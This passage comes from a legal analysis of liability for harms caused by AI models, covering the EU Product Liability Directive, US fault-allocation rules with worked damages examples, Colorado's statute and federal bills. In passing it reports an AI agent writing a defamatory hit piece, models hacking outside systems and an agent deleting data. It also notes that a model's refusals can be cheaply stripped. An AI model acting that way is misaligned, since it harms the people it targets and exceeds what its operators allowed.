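Shambaugh has found clues to the operator's location but hasn't published them, because he doesn't want a witch hunt. He could try to identify the operator by suing a "John Doe" and seeking the account's records from GitHub, the site where the agent submitted its code. He did know who was responsible when a reporter for the magazine Ars Technica used AI to fabricate quotations from him in an article about the affair. The reporter apologized, and the magazine admitted the error in a statement.

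Even if Shambaugh found the operator, important evidence may be gone. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. Yao would let courts hold missing logs against whoever controlled the logging, but federal courts let a jury presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the other side destroyed them to keep them out of the lawsuit. The companies whose hosted models the operator used may each have part of the record. If all the models had run on the operator's own machine, no company would have a copy.

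Shambaugh wants rules that would let people trace an agent to its owner and that platforms would have to enforce. Such rules could work for agents that need an account on a site like GitHub, but they would not affect a model that someone runs on a laptop and uses only for private chats.

Many users couldn't pay a large judgment. A standard American home insurance policy covers bodily injury and property damage, but it covers defamation only if the owner has bought extra cover. It also excludes harm that the owner intended. A victim is better off if the user was running the model for work, since employers are generally liable for harm that employees carelessly cause as part of their jobs. Shambaugh thinks his quick public reply limited the damage to his reputation, so he might not recover much even from a rich operator.

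Sometimes the injured person is also the user. A teenager who harms himself after talking to a model on his own computer has no separate user to sue, and his own conduct may reduce what he recovers from anyone else. If a parent installed the model for him, he may not be able to sue the parent, because many states restrict children's claims against their parents for negligent supervision. He would have to seek compensation from the companies and fine-tuners that supplied the model and its software.

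## The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, a person harmed by a model running on their own computer will soon be able to claim against some of its suppliers without proving carelessness. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. In May, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the published text, which had set the start date one day too late. No court has applied the directive yet.

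The 1985 rules still govern older products, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update can bring an old product under the new rules. European law normally treats each physical item as entering the market separately, so a kettle sold in 2027 falls under the new rules even if its design is ten years old. It isn't clear whether the same applies to each download of a model first released in 2025.

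### Software as a product

The directive's definition of a product includes software, whereas American courts are still deciding whether ChatGPT is a product. Recital 13, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain the directive's purpose, adds that software is a product whether people install it or use it over the internet. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore fail under the directive.

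It is less certain whether the directive covers model weights. Recital 13 lists AI systems as software but excludes information, including the content of digital files and "mere source code". A developer could argue that a weights file is excluded because it is only a table of numbers that does nothing until a program loads it. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker and the management scholar Matthias Holweg treat models as covered in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. They seem right, since the recital includes software because running it can cause damage, and weights cause damage in the same way.

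Developers may also argue that bad advice is information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The court held that the mistake didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company would cite this case, but the claimant could answer that a chatbot's software produces the advice itself, whereas a newspaper only carries advice somebody has written.

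### Who can be liable

The main defendant is the manufacturer, meaning anyone who develops a product or puts their own name on it. A company that rebrands Qwen is therefore a manufacturer. The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable if another manufacturer built it into a product or agreed to its inclusion.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or a representative in the EU whom the manufacturer has authorised in writing. A European company that sells an app containing Qwen is arguably an importer. Importers must be acting commercially, so a consumer who downloads Qwen at home isn't one, and there may be nobody in Europe to sue. Fulfilment companies, which store and dispatch goods, can be liable as a last resort, but downloads don't require their services.

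Distributors are liable only if they fail to name a responsible company in the EU, or the distributor that supplied them, within a month of the injured person's request. The same applies to online platforms that let consumers buy from traders, if an average consumer would think the platform, or someone under its control, was the supplier. A model hub that shows the uploader's name on every page probably doesn't give that impression. But a court might decide that the hub is itself a distributor. Naming Alibaba in China would then not be enough on a literal reading, and the hub could have to pay for a defect in Alibaba's Qwen models.

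When several companies are liable, an injured person can collect the whole loss from any one of them. A hacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the company owes, though the injured person's own fault can. No contract can exclude or limit this liability, so the disclaimer in the MIT licence has no effect against an injured person, even one who accepted the licence.

### What damage counts

Only human beings can claim, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which would cover some of the delusions alleged in the ChatGPT lawsuits. National law determines whether claimants can also get compensation for pain and suffering. The directive removes the old €500 deduction for property damage (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

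Under the directive, people can claim compensation if an AI agent deletes their family photographs, unless they can restore them from a backup for free, but not if an agent loses their savings. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries but not for lost money. The directive doesn't cover privacy violations or discrimination either. Scott Shambaugh could not have used it to claim for damage to his reputation, nor could people whose conversations leaked from an exposed Ollama server.

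### How judges assess a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, a standard that resembles the American consumer expectations test. Judges consider how the manufacturer presents the product, who its intended users are, and how people will foreseeably use it, including how children will predictably misbehave with it. Warnings alone can't make a defective product safe, so a developer gains little by listing every known danger in a model's documentation.

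Judges must also consider a product's ability to learn after release. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. This weakens the argument that nobody could have predicted a model's particular reply.

Manufacturers have a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the company itself knew. The defence would rarely work for a model that often encourages self-harm, because developers already know how to test for that. It might work for a hidden tendency that no existing test could find. Member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances, and Finland intends to keep its existing exclusion, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

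A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after release unless the product was still within its control, which includes being able to supply updates. Ollama updates its software automatically, so if the directive covers the company at all, it could be liable for failing to supply a necessary security fix. It would not be liable for harm that resulted from a user ignoring a fix it had supplied. The directive doesn't make clear whether a developer that can only post a better version of its weights still has control. Posting a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

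### Evidence and presumptions

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways. For example, once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and to compile it in a form that people can understand. Reed Smith considers this a significant change in countries where parties have had little access to each other's documents. Courts can also order claimants to disclose evidence, so someone who ran a model at home may have to hand over their chats.

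The court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant withholds evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned, like a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect.

The most important presumption for AI applies when proof would be excessively difficult because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example, and claimants don't have to explain a model's inner workings. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions. Hacker and Holweg call the result a "far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof". That overstates it, because a claimant who can't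 show that a defect was likely still loses. Finland and Sweden have proposed easier conditions for this presumption. Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this, because it generally prohibits national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

These rules help much more with explaining why a model behaved badly than with proving which model it was, since a developer can't disclose records it never had. The three-year limit for bringing a claim leaves time to look for an anonymous uploader, because it doesn't start until the injured person knows, or should know, whom to sue. But the right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product reached the market.

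### The exemption for free and open-source software

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". Both conditions are hard to apply to open-weight models.

Recital 14 describes free and open-source software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve it. The MIT licence on DeepSeek-R1 allows all of this. Meta's Llama licence doesn't, because it prohibits some uses and requires the very largest companies to ask for permission. On a plain reading, Llama falls outside the directive's open-source exemption even if Meta earns nothing from it. An awkward consequence is that a developer may lose the exemption by forbidding people to use its model for fraud or weapons.

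Even a permissive licence may not qualify a model for the exemption, because weights aren't source code in the usual sense. As Özcan and colleagues explain, people who have only the weights can't reproduce a model from scratch, and the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires more openness than that. A strict judge could therefore refuse the exemption to nearly every open-weight model, while a more lenient judge would say that weights play the same role as source code because they are what people study and modify. The lenient reading better fits the exemption's purpose of protecting research and innovation.

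Charging a price for software counts as commercial activity. So does collecting personal data, unless the supplier uses it only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Uploading software to an open repository doesn't count by itself, and nonprofit organisations are usually outside commercial activity. A university that posts a model with a scientific paper should fall outside the directive.

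Alibaba and DeepSeek are much harder to classify because they also sell related services, which raises the same doubt under American law. Recital 26 supports treating their releases as commercial, since it covers free products supplied in a sponsoring campaign. But if selling something else were enough to make a company's free releases commercial, the exemption would protect few of the businesses that write open-source software. The text can be read either way, so a company with paid services would be unwise to rely on the exemption until the Court of Justice has ruled.

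An exempt developer can still be liable for carelessness under national law. Hacker and Holweg cite a 2013 case in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it knew its autocomplete was suggesting defamatory search terms. They expect courts to apply similar reasoning to language models. An open-weight developer that learned of a problem could at least warn people and replace the file.

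Under the directive, a company that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, and the original developer is not. For example, if the company behind LM Studio is acting commercially, it is liable for defects in the copy of llama.cpp inside its app, but llama.cpp's unpaid contributors are not.

Recital 18 probably protects the maker of a runner when a user later adds a model, such as a file from Hugging Face, because a manufacturer doesn't consent to an addition merely by making it technically possible or by recommending certain brands. But the directive also gives the example of a smart television advertised as including a video app that the buyer has to download from another company. The television's manufacturer is liable for defects in the app. The maker of a runner advertised as coming with a particular model would likewise be liable for defects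 in the model.

### When a fine-tuner becomes the manufacturer

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially is treated as its manufacturer. The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part the change didn't affect. This defence is less useful for a fully fine-tuned model than for a refurbished washing machine, because the model may have no unaffected part.

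Product safety law determines which changes are substantial. If it sets no threshold, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates, changes or increases a danger. This test could wrongly protect someone who strips out a model's refusals. If a careful developer has already assessed that risk, the change was foreseen, and the person who made it might not be treated as the manufacturer.

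The requirement about control can have an even odder result for open models, because a manufacturer's control includes modifications that it "authorises or consents to", and an open licence authorises everyone to modify the model. A literal reading would keep the original developer responsible for someone else's fine-tuning, and the fine-tuner might not become a manufacturer under this rule. Hacker and Holweg assume that the original developer no longer controls the modified model, and a court would probably try to reach the same conclusion.

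They think the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, should set the threshold rather than the General Product Safety Regulation, because the AI Act is more specific. The AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider" of a model. In their view, anyone whose changes make them a new provider automatically becomes the new manufacturer.

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model rarely becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, quoted by PYMNTS, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, that means the modification must use more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, Freshfields reports, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic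 risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

Almost no fine-tuner comes close to the threshold. The computing power needed to train a given model grows roughly in line with the number of tokens, so if the original developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a fine-tuner would have to use about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. A hobbyist's collection of romantic dialogue might contain 10 million, or 1/500,000 of that. Removing safeguards can take even less data. Gomes cites an experiment that compromised a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20.

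Hacker and Holweg would therefore add "consequence scanning", a structured check of whom a change might harm and how. A modification would count as substantial if it crossed the compute threshold or if the check revealed a major risk. Altering weights to remove refusals would normally qualify. Training a chatbot on human feedback that overlooked signs of psychological distress would also qualify if the chatbot then gave advice encouraging suicide. Writing a new system prompt usually wouldn't count as a substantial modification.

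This test is sensible, but it comes from Hacker and Holweg, not the Commission. If courts linked the two laws as they suggest but kept the Commission's threshold, the modification rule would apply to hardly any fine-tuners. It would be better to keep the laws separate, because a threshold designed to spare small companies paperwork is poorly suited to deciding who should compensate an injured person.

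Many commercial fine-tuners will count as manufacturers anyway because they sell the result under their own name. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) identifies a similar exception to the AI Act's compute threshold.

Hacker and Holweg would divide responsibility between the developer and the fine-tuner by running the same tests on the original and modified models. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the fine-tuner alone would be liable. If the original also produces it in a statistically significant number of cases, its developer would be liable too, at least when the modification made the danger worse. But with enough test runs, even a very rare output becomes statistically significant. A court should ask whether the original produced harmful outputs often enough to be less safe than the public could expect.

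### A companion app on a laptop

Suppose an Italian university publishes a model under the MIT licence. A start-up in Berlin fine-tunes it on romantic dialogue, and in January 2027 starts selling a companion app that runs the model entirely on the customer's laptop. Clara, a German customer with bipolar disorder, tells the app about her medication, and the app encourages her to stop taking it. She stops, and a few weeks later she is hospitalised with a manic episode.

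If the court accepts that weights can be open-source software, the university is exempt. The start-up isn't, because it charges for the app. As the manufacturer, it is liable for the whole product, including the university's model. So Clara doesn't have to prove that the fine-tuning was a substantial modification, or establish whether the danger came from the original weights or the start-up's training. The start-up is responsible for less under the AI Act. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that sells a modestly fine-tuned model under its own brand is the provider of an AI system but not of the underlying model.

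Clara's illness counts as damage. She can argue that the app is defective because people with mental illness will foreseeably use a companion app, and a notice saying it isn't a doctor doesn't make it safe. The start-up may cite the horseradish case in reply. Clara has the chats on her laptop, and the court can order the start-up to disclose its safety tests. Relapse is a typical result of stopping such medication, so the presumption of causation should help her. The start-up could still try to prove that she would have stopped taking it anyway, or ask the court to reduce her compensation because she didn't consult her doctor.

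Her claim against the start-up looks strong, but she may recover little if the company is bankrupt. She could sue the university only under national law, and she would have to prove that it was careless. Member states are allowed, but not required, to set up compensation schemes for people in her position.

If the start-up had used Qwen, and a court considered Qwen's release commercial, Clara could also claim against Alibaba for a defect in the weights. Alibaba would try to prove that the defect came from the app's design. If a hobbyist had made the same companion and given it away under an open licence, Clara would probably have no claim under the directive.

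### Late national laws and the withdrawn AI directive

Clara also needs Germany to have adopted the new rules, because member states have to write a directive into their own law. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith. Twelve more had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) told German readers on 1 December that the new law would cover apps from 9 December, which suggests that Germany will be ready. Austria almost certainly won't be, since Januschewsky reported on 4 December that its government had not yet sent its bill to parliament.

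These delays matter because a directive doesn't normally create obligations between private parties until a country has written it into national law. An Austrian in Clara's position would have to rely on existing Austrian law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. She might also be able to claim compensation from the state because it missed the deadline.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that do depend on fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Commission also said it foresaw no agreement on the proposal. Hacker and Holweg call the withdrawal potentially "hasty and ill-conceived".

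Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger and wanted a new act that would also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. The AI Act sets obligations for companies but doesn't give injured people a general right to compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal.

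The largest gaps are harms that the product liability rules don't cover, such as damage to someone's reputation, and suppliers they exempt, such as the university and the hobbyist. The withdrawn directive would have only partly filled these gaps. Its right to demand evidence applied to high-risk AI systems, which wouldn't include most companion apps. For other AI systems, courts could have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output if that link was excessively difficult to prove, but Clara would still have had to prove the fault.

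## Dividing one loss: American statutes, bills and a worked example

Under the European directive, an injured person can collect the whole recoverable loss from any one liable company. Many American states limit this right, and the limits matter most when the person mainly to blame has disappeared, as an anonymous fine-tuner easily can.

### How juries and courts divide fault

A jury that finds several people at fault normally assigns each a percentage of the fault, but there is no formula for doing so. The Restatement suggests considering how each person behaved, including how much they knew about the risk, and how closely that behaviour was connected to the harm. Yao points out that tort law has long had ways of splitting liability among several parties, and thinks records of what the user and the AI did could help courts apply them.

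An injured person's own share of the fault reduces what they can recover, a rule known as comparative fault. In California, someone who is 55 percent at fault still recovers 45 percent of the loss. Most states bar recovery at a cut-off of 50 or 51 percent. In Florida, for example, the same person would recover nothing. A few states, including Maryland and North Carolina, still use the older rule of contributory negligence, under which being even 1 percent at fault usually defeats a negligence claim. Juries generally compare a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, which should help teenagers who trusted a chatbot.

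States also differ on how much each defendant owes. Under several liability, each pays only its own share, and the injured person loses the share of anyone who is bankrupt or missing. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the whole recoverable loss from any one liable defendant, who can then seek the others' shares from them (a claim for "contribution"). Many states combine the two rules. Pennsylvania, for example, generally makes a defendant jointly liable only if it bears at least 60 percent of the fault. California uses joint liability for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, and several liability for noneconomic losses, such as pain and distress.

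Defenders of joint liability say that when a wrongdoer can't be found, a careless company should bear that wrongdoer's share of the loss, not the person the company helped to injure. Critics answer that a company with a tenth of the fault can end up paying nearly everything because it is rich and easy to find. Both arguments are stronger for open-weight models than for most products, because many of the people who alter a model are hard to trace.

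### A million-dollar loss

Suppose Daniel, an adult, runs a fine-tuned medical model on his own computer. It recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, he takes it, and his kidneys fail. He loses $1,000,000, of which $400,000 is economic and $600,000 is noneconomic. He sues for negligence, and a jury divides the fault as follows:

- The developer has 20 percent, because it tested the original model's medical advice too little.
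- The fine-tuner has 50 percent, for making the advice worse and not checking it.
- The hub has 10 percent, for ignoring reports about the file.
- The maker of the runner has 10 percent, because its program dropped the start of the conversation, where Daniel had mentioned his kidney disease, without telling him.
- Daniel has 10 percent, for ignoring the label on the bottle.

These percentages are invented, and many courts would dismiss the claims against the hub and the maker of the runner before a jury considered them. The fine-tuner used a disposable email address, and nobody can find them.

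Under several liability, Daniel collects $200,000 from the developer and $100,000 each from the hub and the maker of the runner, for a total of $400,000. He does not recover the fine-tuner's $500,000 share or his own $100,000 share.

Under joint and several liability, the court deducts only Daniel's 10 percent, and he can collect the remaining $900,000 from any of the three defendants he can find, though he would probably choose the developer.

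California's rule for negligence treats economic and noneconomic loss separately. The economic loss of $400,000, less 10 percent, is $360,000, and he can collect all of it from any one defendant. Of the $600,000 noneconomic loss, the developer owes 20 percent, or $120,000, and the other two owe $60,000 each. Those shares add up to $240,000, so he can collect $600,000 in total.

Suppose instead that the jury finds neither the hub nor the maker of the runner at fault, and divides responsibility among the other three in the same proportions as before. Those three had 80 points between them, so the developer's share rises to 20/80, or 25 percent, the fine-tuner's to 62.5 percent and Daniel's to 12.5 percent. Daniel would now get $250,000 under several liability and $875,000 under joint liability. In California he would get 87.5 percent of the economic loss ($350,000) and 25 percent of the noneconomic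 loss ($150,000), or $500,000 in all.

| Rule | Five parties at fault | Hub and runner's maker not at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $400,000 | $250,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $900,000 | $875,000 |
| California's rule for negligence | $600,000 | $500,000 |

Losing the hub and the maker of the runner as defendants costs Daniel $150,000 under several liability, but only $25,000 under joint liability if the developer can pay. Several liability therefore gives his lawyers good reason to sue everyone in the chain.

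The California figure depends heavily on the kind of loss. When a teenager dies, most of the parents' loss is usually noneconomic, because few parents relied on the child's earnings. If only $50,000 of the million were economic and the fault were divided among all five as before, the same rule would produce $425,000 ($45,000 plus $380,000), barely more than under several liability.

### The fine-tuner's half

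If the developer pays Daniel the full $900,000 under joint liability, it will want the others to contribute, and somebody must absorb the fine-tuner's share. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who ran a jury experiment on AI cases, cite two California appeals court decisions from 1983 on this problem. In one of them, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, the court divided an insolvent defendant's share between the other two in proportion to their fault, so shares of 10 and 40 percent became 20 and 80 percent. Under that approach, the developer would end up paying $450,000, and the hub and the maker of the runner would pay $225,000 each.

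In *Ambriz v. Kress*, however, the injured driver, who was also at fault, bore part of an insolvent defendant's share. If a court treated the missing fine-tuner in the same way, Daniel would bear a fifth of the fine-tuner's 50% share, because he has 10 of the remaining 50 percentage points of fault. His recovery would fall from $900,000 to $800,000 under full joint liability, and from $600,000 to $560,000 under California's current rule, which makes defendants jointly liable only for economic damages.

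This approach is attractive because everyone who was careless, including the injured person, covers part of the missing person's share, so no single company has to cover all of it.

To reduce its share of the fault, the developer would also need evidence that the unknown fine-tuner was negligent. In *Wilson v. Ritto* (2003), a California appeals court refused to let a doctor shift part of the blame onto other doctors without such evidence. Comparing the two models' answers would show only that the fine-tuning made the advice worse, not that the fine-tuner failed to take reasonable care. If the developer can't prove negligence, the jury has to divide all the fault among the other four. Daniel's share becomes 20 percent, and he can recover $800,000 even under several liability.

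A hub with legal immunity raises a similar question, because it may have been careless even though nobody can sue it. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), a worker hurt by a grape harvester sued its manufacturer. California's supreme court held that the manufacturer didn't have to pay the employer's share of the noneconomic damages, although workers' compensation law protected the employer from lawsuits. But in *Richards v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the same court didn't let an asbestos company assign a share to tobacco companies, because the statute protecting them meant they had committed no wrong by selling cigarettes. It isn't clear which case a hub protected by Section 230 would resemble. If its 10 percent stayed in the calculation, Daniel would recover $540,000 in California.

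### Strict liability in one chain of distribution

California doesn't divide noneconomic damages among companies that are strictly liable for distributing the same defective product. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), which involved a cyclist injured by a defective bicycle, an appeals court held that each company in the chain of distribution owes the whole amount. Strict liability doesn't depend on carelessness, so there is no fault to divide between a manufacturer and a shop. Daniel's own fault still reduces his damages, so he could collect $900,000 from any one company in the chain, $300,000 more than in a negligence case.

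The plaintiff would first have to persuade the court that the model is a product and that the defendants distributed it commercially, and then show which product was defective. If the original weights already gave the dangerous advice, the developer is part of the chain of distribution. If the fine-tuning introduced the defect, the developer can argue that it supplied a sound component, and the chain consists of those who distributed the altered file. A software maker that offered the file in its catalogue could then owe $900,000, even though it contributed less to the harm than anyone except perhaps the hub.

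A software maker is in a better position if the user loaded the file from somewhere else, because its program is a separate product. In *Arena v. Owens-Corning* (1998), a California appeals court let an asbestos company limit its noneconomic damages to its own share where several companies' products had contributed to the illness. Daniel's lawyers should therefore plead strict liability as well as negligence, and find out where he got the file.

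### Colorado divides fault by intended use

A Colorado statute sets a rule for dividing fault between AI companies, but only for discrimination. *Senate Bill 26-189* became law on 14 May 2026 and replaces the state's earlier AI act. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk writes that this start date depends on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules in time, but the act's effective-date clause contains no such condition.

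Section 6-1-1707 requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. It doesn't create joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits, or assign a share to the victim unless existing law does. An earlier Colorado proposal, *A Bill for an Act*, would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for violations resulting from the deployer's use of the system.

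A developer is liable under this section only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. The act also voids contracts that would make a developer or deployer cover liability for the other's discrimination. This rule has an exception for developers that gave deployers the required information but whose systems somebody used in an unintended way. Either company can still buy insurance.

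An employer in Denver might rank job applicants with a fine-tuned version of Qwen that marks down older people. The fine-tuner is a developer under the act if it advertised the model for hiring. Alibaba probably isn't, because the definition excludes a company whose component ends up in such a system without its actual knowledge, and one whose system an unaffiliated person has modified for a different use. If a court assigned 60 percent of the fault to the fine-tuner and 40 percent to the employer, and the fine-tuner had vanished, an applicant could collect only 40 percent of the damages unless existing law made the employer jointly liable.

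Linking liability to intended use makes sense when the developer sells a hiring tool to employers. It works less well for a general open-weight model, because a developer that publishes weights and says little about their uses leaves the intended use unclear. The act gives such a developer a reason to keep its documentation vague, or to say that nobody should use the model for hiring while knowing that some people will.

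The act creates no new right to sue, and it doesn't cover injuries like Daniel's. It leaves product liability law as it is.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025) is a much broader proposal that would let people injured by an AI system sue under federal law. U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025, and BillTrack50's *US S2937* lists it as in committee since that day.

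The bill would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. They would also be strictly liable if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse. The bill would cover harms that negligence law usually leaves out, including financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress.

It has no exemption for open-source software or open weights. A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, whether for personal or commercial use or for use by others. This definition would end the argument over whether giving a model away counts as commercial distribution, and would cover a hobbyist who posts a fine-tuned companion. It might also cover llama.cpp's volunteers, because the definition of an AI system includes software that "facilitates" predictions using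 machine learning. Licence terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, probably including the disclaimer in the MIT licence.

A deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including someone who runs one at home. The bill would treat a deployer as a developer if they substantially modify the system, or if they intentionally misuse it and the misuse causes the harm. But a change counts as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. An open licence authorises everyone to make changes, so the European directive's awkward result could recur. A fine-tuner might not count as a modifier, and the original developer might not be able to use the defence that somebody else's modification was the sole cause of the harm. The fine-tuner would probably still be liable as a developer in their own right, since the bill's definition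 of design includes fine-tuning.

Under Section 302, if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise can't be made to answer, the deployer may be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. A clinic that ran Qwen for its patients could therefore have to pay for a defect in Alibaba's weights. The clinic could try to recover the money from Alibaba, and could leave the case if Alibaba joined it and could pay, as long as the clinic hadn't modified or misused the model.

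This rule works well for a clinic, which chose the model and can buy insurance. It doesn't help Daniel, because he ran the model himself and so is its only obvious deployer. It could also be very harsh on private users. Someone who runs a free model at home could be strictly liable in place of an untraceable developer if a defect in the model injures a neighbour. Limiting the rule to people who deploy AI for others would avoid this.

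The bill is confusing about cases in which the developer and the deployer both contributed to the harm. It makes them "jointly and severally liable", but only for the part of the harm that each one's own conduct caused. Under joint and several liability, a defendant can normally owe more than its own part, so a court would have to decide which half of the provision to follow. In a case with numbers like Daniel's, the decision could be worth $500,000.

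Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before making an AI system available there. Claimants then wouldn't have to serve documents in China, but they still might not be able to collect a judgment there. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a developer without an agent from making its system available, though copies already downloaded would keep working.

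### The Senate proposals of September 2026

Several senators took up liability again in September 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked into outside systems. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley announced a bill on 29 September, the day before a hearing on the issue. The bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. Hawley said that if a recklessly made product crashes a hospital emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible".

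The bill, called the AI Agent Accountability Act, also has a Democratic sponsor, Chris Murphy. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes it as an amendment to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. On this account, an operator would be liable if it knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable for failing to adopt reasonable safeguards if it knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack.

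The test for developers in this account is closer to negligence than to the recklessness that Roll Call describes. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Almost any developer of a strong coding model should know that the model can hack, so under a test closer to negligence, liability would depend almost entirely on which safeguards are reasonable. This matters for open weights because a company that hosts its model can point to monitoring and account bans, while an open-weight developer can point only to training that users can undo and to its decision about whether to publish.

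In *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, Graham (2026) wrote on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, while a Roll Call article published the same day called it upcoming. Neither account describes a rule for dividing a loss between an operator and a developer. The bill doesn't appear to have become law.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that state tort law could already hold AI companies accountable, but he also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. He warned that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee focused more on competing with China.

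Earlier that month, senators were negotiating a different approach, a duty of care. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they were considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That could prevent some injuries, but it wouldn't by itself compensate anyone.

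In the House, Representative Lori Trahan followed in October with the CLAIM Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. By contrast, the White House's framework would stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful conduct.

### Whom mock jurors blame

The worked example assumes that a jury assigns all the fault to people and companies, as American law requires. Even in California, where AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, jurors may still think the AI is partly to blame. The November 2026 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame when the law doesn't let jurors assign it to the AI.

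The study recruited 199 Americans online, and each judged two of four invented cases. In one, a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In another, a man gave a friend with kidney problems an AI-written weight-loss plan. The other two involved a leaked manuscript and an AI agent that deleted business data.

The participants divided the fault three times, first among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, the participants learned some of the legal rules for turning fault into money and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

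Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both cases, 69 (36 percent) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of them. Participants faulted the AI more often in the manuscript (40 percent) and data-loss (37 percent) cases than in the kidnapping (16 percent) and diet (10 percent) cases. The researchers had written the manuscript and data-loss cases so that the deployer helped to cause the harm.

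Where the AI's share went depends on what one thinks should have happened to it. Three participants all began by giving the victim 10 percent, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. When they could no longer blame the AI, they divided its share in different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Raised every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
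| Moved blame from the deployer to the others | 25% | 30% | 45% |

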